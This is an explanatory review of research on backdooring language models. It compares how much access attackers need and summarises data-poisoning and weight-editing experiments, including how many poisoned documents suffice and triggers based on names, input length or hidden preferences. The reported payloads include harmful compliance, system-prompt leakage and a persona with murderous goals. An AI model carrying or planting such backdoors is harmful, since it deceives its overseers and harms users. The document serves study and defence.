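# How Much Access an Attacker Needs to Backdoor a Language Model

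## What a language model backdoor is and what access an attacker needs

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen condition, called the trigger, occurs. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, the length of the input, or a situation such as a payment form on a web page. The payload is what the attacker makes the model do once the trigger occurs, such as give a wrong answer or insert a harmful line into a program it is writing. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so someone who tests it on ordinary questions will probably notice nothing.

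Early researchers assumed the attacker could alter a model's training. Later researchers got similar results by writing to other things, such as the instructions an operator gives the model, the documents it reads, or a small program that ships in the same file as the model. Attacks differ greatly in the access they require, meaning what the attacker must be able to write to and whether the attacker must act again when the model is in use.

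### Conditional, dormant and lasting

Papers use the word "backdoor" in different ways, but most uses share three features. A backdoor is conditional, because the payload depends on the trigger. It is dormant, meaning the planted behaviour does not appear without the trigger. It is also persistent, because the attacker plants it once and it remains for later requests.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, expresses the first two marks as a formula, which condenses to this:

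$$P_{\theta}(a \mid s) = T(s)\,P_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,P_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s), \qquad s = (x, e, m, h)$$

Here *a* is the model's output or action, and *s* is the state of the system apart from its weights. The state has four parts: *x* is the current conversation; *e* is the surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions; *m* is memory and configuration; and *h* is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions. θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. *T* is a test that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, so only one of the two terms applies at a time. The formula does not specify where the rule is located. An attacker can build it into θ, but text in *m*, *e* or *h* can produce the same split without changing the weights the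 developer released. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for a rule in the weights and wants authors to state the location in every other case.

The formula does not include time, and persistence is the most loosely defined of the three marks of a backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts a backdoor as persistent if it survives a reload of the model, a restart of the software and redistribution of the file. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, measuring how well the effect holds up after further training on clean data, after defences, or on a new task. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) likewise requires the backdoor to survive after someone has repeated the model's safety training. An attack can easily pass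 the weaker test and still fail the stricter one, so readers can conclude little from "persistent" in a paper's title until they know which test the paper used.

An ordinary jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It exploits a weakness the model already has, rather than one an attacker planted. It therefore also works on an unaltered copy of the model, where a backdoor's trigger will usually do nothing. A backdoor can have the same effect as a jailbreak, because an attacker may choose "comply with harmful requests" as the payload. Several of the experiments below use this payload.

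Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one, such as a sentence hidden in an email that tells an assistant to forward the whole inbox. Whether an injection plants a backdoor depends on its effect. On its own, an injection acts when the model reads it and has no influence once the email leaves the model's context. It plants a backdoor if it gets the assistant to save a conditional rule that the assistant will read again later.

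Some authors define backdoors more broadly. The seven representative backdoors in *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) include attacks whose persistence the paper describes as short-term. One of them, BadChain, puts doctored worked examples into the prompt. The attack is conditional and dormant, but it lasts only as long as those examples stay in the prompt.

### Origins in image classifiers

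Backdoors predate today's language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% from a small number of added training examples, and showed that physical objects could serve as triggers. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns what the attacker wants.

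Gu and colleagues imagined two attackers. One is a company that a customer pays to train a model. The other uploads a malicious model to an online repository and waits for someone to download it.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether she can return a pair of shoes. The answer depends on text and numbers that many people wrote, some of them years earlier.

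The model's developer first collects training data, much of it from sources the developer does not control. Training on that data produces the model's numerical weights. Training usually happens in stages, and an attacker can target any of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human feedback as points of entry. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, alter and republish it. Someone who has the weights can also edit them directly.

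The shop probably runs a compressed version of the model rather than the developer's original files. Volunteers and small firms make these versions to run on cheaper machines, and Fogel and colleagues point out that deployers depend heavily on these intermediaries. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, one file holds the weights and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text. The template marks which words come from the operator, the user and the assistant, and it can contain conditions and loops. Anyone who repackages the file can rewrite the template without changing the weights.

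The shop then writes a system prompt, which goes before the user's messages and contains the operator's standing instructions, such as "be polite" and "discuss only our products." A dishonest employee or an intruder in the shop's systems could change this prompt.

When the customer sends her question, the software looks up the returns policy and copies in the relevant passages. If the assistant has persistent memory, meaning notes that it stores in one session and reads in later ones, the software also adds the assistant's notes about her from last time. The chat template combines all this with the system prompt and her message to form the context, which is all the text a model receives for one response. An attacker who can edit a web page, a shared document or a stored note can add text to the context. The customer can too, but only through her own message.

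Many assistants are also agents, meaning that they work through a task in steps and call other programs along the way. An agent's context grows as it works. Feng and colleagues describe each step as producing a plan, some retrieved memory and the output of a tool, all of which the software adds to the context of the next step. A sentence that enters at step two can therefore still influence the agent at step nine.

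An attacker can plant the rule in one place and have the trigger arrive through another. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classifies poisoning a robot's training data as an attack on training, even though the robot's camera picks up the trigger years later. Similarly, a phrase in the customer's message may activate a backdoor in the weights, the template or a stored note, and the transcript alone may not reveal which.

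### The claimed progression

Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research, describe the field's history as a steady fall in the access an attacker needs. The first attacks required access to the training data or the training process. Later attacks on deployment, such as rewriting the system prompt, left training alone but required control over how someone runs the model. Prompt injection required only interaction at run time. Their own attack, an altered chat template, requires only the ability to distribute a file. They compare the four kinds of attack on eight properties an attacker would want, as follows.

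| Property | Training-time poisoning | System-prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Altered chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without access to training | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Works without control of deployment | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Works without access at run time | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leaves the weights unmodified | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Persists after a reload of the model | yes | no | no | yes |
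| Evades scans by distribution platforms | yes | not applicable | not applicable | yes |
| Keeps the payload out of reach of input filters | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Costs the attacker little | no | partly | yes | yes |

The last column is all "yes", which is less surprising than it looks because the inventors of the attack also chose the rows. The first three rows do not show the requirements steadily decreasing from one attack to the next. Training-time poisoning already works without control of deployment or access at run time. Moving from training data to system prompts drops one requirement but adds these two. Prompt injection then removes the need to control deployment, and the altered template removes the need for access at run time. Compared with training-time poisoning, only the altered template removes a requirement without adding another.

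Even that advantage depends on what "access to training" means. It could mean slipping text into a company's training set, or it could mean downloading an open-weight model, training it further at home and publishing the result, which requires nobody else's cooperation. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, does the latter, as did the second attacker in Gu and colleagues (2017). This attacker needs the same permission as the template attacker, an account on a site where people download models. The template attacker does need less computing and skill, because the altered part adds fewer than ten lines, but that difference belongs in the row about cost.

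The entry on persistence for system prompts is debatable too. Fogel and colleagues say earlier work on altered system prompts achieved persistent influence, yet their table lists "no" for persistence. Both can be right, because reloading the model file does not restore an altered system prompt, but an operator who keeps the prompt in a configuration file will load it again at every restart.

The dates do not fit a sequence either. The main papers that Fogel and colleagues cite for prompt injection are from 2023, and the ones they cite for attacks on deployment are from 2024 and 2025. They order the attacks by access, from more to less, and this order seems chronological only because of how they present it.

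They cite only one source for the historical trend towards less access, the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), and it does not support that trend. Li and colleagues sort attacks into four types by what each requires, but do not discuss how those requirements changed over time. Data poisoning requires the training data. Weight editing and the manipulation of hidden states (the model's internal activity while it computes an answer) both require the weights and knowledge of the model's internals. The fourth type plants faulty reasoning in the prompt, and in their table it requires neither training data nor weights. They rate data poisoning "high" for practicality and the prompt-based attack only "medium", which if anything favours data poisoning, the oldest method.

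Two other papers offer better evidence of a shift in research. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) states that research has moved to attacks at run time or during light customisation, because outsiders can seldom reach the training data of large commercial models. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) see a trend towards attacks with little or no further training, which they attribute to the saving in computation. Researchers have therefore probably changed what they study, but this doesn't establish whether attackers now need less access than they did in 2017. A single scale from "more access" to "less" is too crude to answer that question.

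### Five questions for comparing attacks

*MetaBackdoor* (2026), which presents a backdoor triggered by input length, argues that papers on backdoors often describe the attack scenario vaguely or inconsistently. Five questions cover most of what matters about an attack scenario.

1. What must the attacker write to? The candidates are the parts of the shop's assistant: training data, weights, chat template, system prompt, retrieved documents, memory and the user's message. Fendley and colleagues add a distinction within training. In data poisoning the victim trains the model on bad examples by the victim's own procedure, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the procedure and hands over a finished model.

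2. Must the attacker act again when the model is in use? In *Kerkoporta* the attacker gives up all control on publishing the model and cannot choose who runs it, so the trigger has to turn up by itself. *MetaBackdoor* treats both cases, one in which the attacker can send queries to the finished system and one in which only innocent users do. An attacker who cannot return will pick a trigger that the intended victims are likely to produce anyway.

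3. How many people does it reach? Poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model, and an altered file everyone who downloads that version. A system prompt reaches one operator's customers. A note in memory may reach a single person, or a whole company if its agents share the store. The trigger narrows this further, since a backdoor that waits for a payment form does nothing to people who never buy anything.

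4. How long does the effect last? The answer may be one response, one session, until someone deletes a document, or through several rounds of retraining. It also depends on what the defender does. Restoring the original chat template removes an altered one completely, whereas a backdoor in the weights may survive an honest attempt to train it away.

5. What does it cost? Money and computing are the obvious part. Full retraining adjusts every weight, but a common shortcut called LoRA, which Zhao and colleagues describe, freezes a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and learns only a correction *AB*, where *A* has size *d* × *r*, *B* has size *r* × *k*, and *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the attacker trains 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million.

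An attacker may also need knowledge of the system, and attacks that require less write access do not always require less knowledge. Feng and colleagues class AgentPoison, an attack on an agent's memory, as "white-box", which means that the attacker has to know the system's internals. BadChain is a "black-box" attack that changes only the prompt and does not require such knowledge, but its effect is short-term, while AgentPoison's is long-term.

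### Measuring success

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. A second measure, clean accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the altered model still handles correctly.

In an invented example, the payload is a link to a fake login page. A tester asks the altered model 100 questions with the trigger added, and the link appears in 85 answers, for an attack success rate of 85%. The tester then asks the same questions without the trigger. The altered model answers 89 correctly and an unaltered copy answers 90, so clean accuracy has dropped by one percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. But the link also appears in 2 of the altered model's answers, so dormancy is not quite perfect. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because a correct answer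 can still contain the link.

A high success rate means little without the corresponding rate for the unaltered model. Li and colleagues used data poisoning to plant a backdoor in each of two open-weight models, so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the poisoned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat complied in 90.9% of trials and the poisoned Mistral-7B-Instruct in 89.8%. Before poisoning, LLaMA had complied in 15.8% of trials with the same trigger and Mistral in 83.2%, so the attack added about 75 points for LLaMA and fewer than 7 for Mistral. The poisoned Mistral model also complied in 57.9% of trials without the trigger, so its backdoor was not dormant in any useful sense.

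The remedy is to compare four cases, as Fogel and colleagues do throughout their experiments: the unaltered system with and without the trigger, and the altered system with and without it. If the payload appears only when the altered system is given the trigger, neither the trigger phrase nor the alteration can have caused it alone.

Clean accuracy suits tasks with one right answer. For models that write essays or code, Fendley and colleagues propose using several measures of clean performance together, because a single score can miss damage in other areas. Attack success rates also do not generalize well across tasks. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, Feng and colleagues found that AgentPoison succeeded in 98% of triggered trials for a coding agent and 49% for a question-answering agent. All such rates count only trials in which the trigger was present, so they do not measure how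 often real users would produce it. For an attacker who cannot come back to supply the trigger, that frequency may matter more than whether the attack succeeds in 49% or 98% of triggered trials.

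## Experiments with poisoned training data

How realistic data poisoning is depends mostly on how much text the attacker must supply, and on whether the victim would notice it.

### How training ties a trigger to a payload

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It usually processes a batch of documents before each adjustment, and a full training run takes many thousands of these steps.

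A poisoned document might contain a paragraph of ordinary text, then the trigger, then the payload. The ordinary text doesn't predict the payload, so the model can improve its predictions only by learning to link the trigger to the payload. Every poisoned document strengthens that link. Clean documents train the model to continue text normally, but they rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link.

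*MetaBackdoor* puts the process in one formula:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,y)\, \in\, D_{\text{clean}}\, \cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\theta}(x),\, y\bigr)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the target output, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the output of the model with weights θ, and the loss ℒ measures the difference between *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) and *y*. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the total loss. Clean and poisoned examples enter the sum in the same way, so the victim's own software installs the backdoor during normal training.

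### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. An early example is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Mislabelling 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to reduce the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the harmless answer from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present. Members of the public who rate a chatbot's answers may have a similar opportunity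 to poison the data.

The backdoor reached the chat model only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. In the last stage of training, the annotator supplies some of the prompts but cannot write the answers, so the chat model has to produce harmful answers by itself before the reward model can reinforce them. When the backdoor did reach the chat model, it worked on harmful topics that the poisoned data had not covered.

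Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, moved the attack to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text collected mainly from the web. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of them, or 100 million tokens. Three of their attacks were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private contents of the prompt, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack changed the model's beliefs and needed no trigger. They then trained each model further on good conversations and preferred answers to make it a chatbot.

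All the attacks except harmful compliance still had a measurable effect after safety training. That attack failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because safety training removed the behavior. The gibberish backdoor was much easier to plant and survived even when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens.

Neither study could establish whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned examples, because each used training sets of a single size. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to attack if the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of it, but not if a fixed number of examples were enough.

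Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

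Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The payload was therefore gibberish. With 250 documents the attack succeeded at every size, and with 100 it failed at every size. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

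The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of its data. Both models learned the backdoor, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed by a factor of about 22.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. They count a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage, and with 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. In the curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the rise ended at about 240 for the smallest model and at 400 or more for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents, the rises for the four model sizes ended much closer together.

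A second set of experiments used a different payload, a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had published from several points in the original training. They varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The amount of clean text in Pythia's earlier training made no difference. Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text, in which case 50 examples in one batch would have less effect than 50 spread over many.

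The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the success rate. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to raise the success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000, of which 90 is 0.09%.

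For the Llama experiments they searched for a simple formula that fitted the results and found this one, in which *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The success rate stays the same as *n* grows if the product of 0.86<sup>β</sup> and ln *n* stays constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so β must rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

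The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is "near-constant" only for a given way of training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, the attacker needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and 90 at the lowest. The order of the training data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 were enough to plant a backdoor, but the clean examples that followed mostly erased it. When they all came at the end, 20 were not enough, though 100 were. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference. An attacker who slips text into another organisation's data controls neither the learning rate nor the order.

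The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained has 13 billion parameters, which is below frontier scale, and their pretraining payloads were only gibberish and a change of language. They chose these payloads because they could measure them without further training. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that it does, because Zhang and colleagues used almost 240 times as many poisoned tokens as there are in 250 documents and still could not plant harmful compliance in pretraining. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of documents needed to plant a very simple payload. It does not account for later training that might remove the backdoor, or for the difficulty of getting text into a web crawl.

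Training on human feedback may also follow a different rule. Rando and Tramèr found that 3% poisoned data planted a backdoor if the chat model trained on the data twice, but the backdoor was weaker than when the model trained once on 5% poisoned data. They took this to mean that the percentage matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Souly and colleagues did not test training on human feedback, so the two results do not conflict.

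### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data made little difference. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the poison hardly works without the extra clean data.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through training data that does not show the trait. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, instructed to answer only in German. Clarke and colleagues asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only replies that were just numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student, on 5,000 of these lists. When they asked the student ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, it never answered in German.

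They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users or for unnamed users. The new student answered in German to 72.0% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave a rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero again when all were poisoned.

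A small calculation with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose that how German the model's answer is depends on the sum of two contributions, one from the task of continuing a number list and one from the name Michael. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is one word, so let the task feature have the value 10 when present and the name feature the value 1, with weights *u* and *v*. Every poisoned example contains both features and has a target of 1, so training needs 10*u* + *v* = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, but training also favours small changes to the original model, which here means the pair with the smallest *u*² + *v*². That pair is *u* = 10/101 and *v* = 1/101, so the task contributes nearly all of the total. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the prediction is *v*, or about 0.01, and the model answers in English.

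Clean lists contain the task without the name and have a target of 0, which adds the requirement that 10*u* = 0. The two requirements together give *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, so all the credit moves to the name, and the model now predicts 1 for the same question from Michael.

The regression model that Clarke and colleagues propose has the same structure, but it allows for limited data and for clean examples that only partly resemble the poison:

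$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*L* is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows on chat questions with the trigger. *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to assign credit to the task and to the trigger, and *c* is much larger because the trigger is the smaller feature. *q* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data with the same task. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 to illustrate the formula. With 5,000 poisoned examples, these constants give an *L* of about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The measured values were close, at 0% and 72%, but this doesn't test the formula because the constants are only illustrative.

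The formula also suggests why Souly and colleagues saw no such effect. As *n<sub>c</sub>* grows, the last term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n<sub>p</sub>*), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With the constants above, doubling the clean examples from 100,000 to 200,000 raises *L* only from 0.760 to 0.765. Their models may already have had so much clean text that adding more provided no further useful contrast.

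Another difference is that Souly and colleagues showed the payload openly in the training data and tested the model on similar text, while the student model trained on number lists had to carry a trait over to a new task. Clarke and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, where clean data was necessary only for spreading the backdoor to new inputs. They added a white patch to images of 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then read almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without clean images in the training data. For the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, the patch worked in only 9.8% of cases without clean images of 0 to 4 and in 60.5% with them.

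This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in pretraining, and one result is evidence against it. In the number-list experiments, very large amounts of clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example. Yet the 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues learned its backdoor even though its training data contained only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch. The formula does not account for batches, so it cannot explain the difference.

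The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. The name is also necessary. Without it, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried. They found the same effect with obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to talk as if it lived in the 19th century. After training on 600 such examples under the name Michael, Qwen3-8B showed this persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

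A third setting involved a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on examples of cheating add an instruction that openly asks for cheating, hoping the model will not cheat when the instruction is absent. After training only on such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When normal examples made up 80% of the data, the rate under the instruction was 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary system prompt stayed near its original level, so the instruction had unintentionally become a weak trigger.

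This helps an attacker, because developers often add suitable clean data anyway. It also means that training a test model on a suspicious batch alone can wrongly suggest to a defender that the batch is safe. The evidence comes from small models, and nearly all of it from LoRA, a shortcut that trains only a small correction to the weights.

Clean data can still weaken a backdoor if it pairs the trigger with a normal answer, because such examples directly contradict the planted rule. *MetaBackdoor* tests this with backdoors triggered by the length of the input. The success rate of a backdoor triggered by one exact length fell from 97% with 20 contradicting examples to 78% with 100. The success rate of a backdoor triggered by any input above a certain length fell by only three percentage points, probably because the same 100 examples covered a much smaller share of the lengths that trigger it.

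### Whether the poison has to be visible

*MetaBackdoor* uses the length of the input as the trigger. A data filter can look for a rare word in the middle of a sentence but not for this trigger. Language models can detect length because they process all the tokens of an input in parallel and need a signal marking each token's position, which also reveals how long the input is. The attacker picks natural texts of the right length and changes only the answers that go with them. With 90 such examples, the average success rate in a text-classification task was 91%. An untouched model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 25% of cases, because that answer was one of four possible topics and often correct.

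The researchers tested whether the backdoor responded to token positions or to some other feature of longer texts. They gave texts of 30 to 60 tokens to a model whose backdoor required at least 90, and changed only the position numbers. Numbering the tokens 0, 2, 4 and so on raised the rate of the attacker's answer from 24% to 82%, and steps of three raised it to 100%. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. The backdoor therefore depended on the distances between tokens. The threshold was imprecise, since inputs a few tokens short of it sometimes activated the backdoor too.

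Length can also trigger more harmful payloads. One model learned to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens, and it did this for prompts that had not appeared in training. Another learned to request an email containing the conversation so far once a chat was long enough, so an innocent user could trigger it by continuing to talk. It made the request correctly in 75% of 32 conversations longer than 700 tokens and in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500. The test was limited, because the researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the real conversation and did not assume that any software would send it. A person who read the poisoned examples would find no odd trigger, but would find wrong labels or answers that recite the system prompt.

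The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used do the reverse, with the name in plain sight and the payload missing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid both in ordinary instruction data. In their basic attack, which has no trigger, they told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a standard set of questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. Students trained on the remaining answers still named the target as their favourite far more often. The attack worked even when teacher and student came from different model families, where earlier subliminal learning had generally failed. An AI judge given a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

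To make a backdoor, Draganov and colleagues had one model rewrite the questions while instructed to admire Ronald Reagan, and separately answer them while instructed to favour Catholicism. They again removed all visible references to either. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The resulting models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the trigger was not specific to Reagan. Using Catholicism to trigger admiration for Reagan worked much less well.

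In the version without a trigger, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, a result that Draganov and colleagues contrast with the finding of Souly and colleagues. The missing trigger may explain the difference, because nothing distinguishes poisoned questions from clean ones and every clean answer therefore trains the model against the planted preference. Draganov and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the Reagan backdoor, so it is unclear whether the percentage also determines success there.

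In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) partly transferred a backdoor from a teacher model to a student through training data that contained neither the trigger nor the triggered behavior. They fine-tuned the teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences with no names or French in them. A student from the same base model, trained on those sequences, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

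This backdoor is weak, and planting it takes a lot of data or extra access. In one version of the experiment, the student learned from 90,000 sequences, but it also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an attacker who only contributes text cannot supply. In the text-only version, the student trained on 4.5 million sequences.

A model can also acquire a trigger by generalizing from its earlier training. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model on the goals of the good robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. No training example had taught it those goals, so searching the data for the payload would have found nothing.

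In another of their experiments, summarised by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained only on 90 poisoned examples adopted a persona with or without the trigger. When the training data also included 3,000 harmless examples that the model had written itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger, so the clean data made the payload dormant rather than stronger. Facts that look harmless individually can still be conspicuous together. When Draganov and colleagues gave their AI judge a description of the attack and a dataset from the same paper that teaches a model to act as Hitler, the judge flagged every poisoned example.

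The attacks differ more in how much of the training data the attacker has to supply than in how well they hide:

| Experiment | Poisoned data | Must the attacker control the whole fine-tuning set? |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents, 0.00016% of pretraining data for the largest model | no |
| *MetaBackdoor*, input length | 90 examples | no |
| Betley and colleagues, persona with a trigger | 90 of 3,090 examples | no, but dormancy depended on the other 3,000 |
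| Clarke and colleagues, German after a name | 5,000 of 105,000 examples | no, but the rest must include similar tasks |
| Draganov and colleagues, Reagan and Catholicism | 25,000 of 50,000 examples | half of it, in the only mixture reported |
| Dubiński and colleagues, French after a female name | all 90,000 or 4.5 million sequences | yes |

An outsider who edits web pages or joins a team of annotators will seldom supply half of a fine-tuning set, but a company that sells datasets might. The owner of a model might too, if other developers train on its answers, which is a common way to build smaller models. In that case the developers collect the poisoned data voluntarily, and the owner may not know that the model has a backdoor to pass on.

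## Experiments with altered model weights

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can plant a backdoor in the private copy, check that it works, and upload the altered file for others to use, all without getting text into anyone else's training data. To plant the backdoor, the attacker can fine-tune the copy briefly on poisoned examples, or calculate a change to selected weights and write it in directly. The attacker can also leave the model unchanged and publish the backdoor in an adapter, a small file of weights that users load on top of the model.

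### Brief fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a private copy ties a trigger to a payload, as data poisoning does, but the attacker also runs the training. This can reduce the number of examples needed, since the attacker can choose the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of repetitions.

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured what fine-tuning achieves with little data before they proposed an alternative. They used GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion weights, and had it label texts as positive or negative. They put a rare word into copies of the training examples, changed the labels of those copies to "negative", and trained the model on the copies and the originals together. They also tested the model on unrelated reading-comprehension questions.

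| Examples available | Attack success rate | Fall in score on unrelated questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,349 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 2.2 hours |
| 1,500 | 97.4% | 26.3% | 0.5 hours |
| 150 | 89.5% | 27.1% | 0.2 hours |
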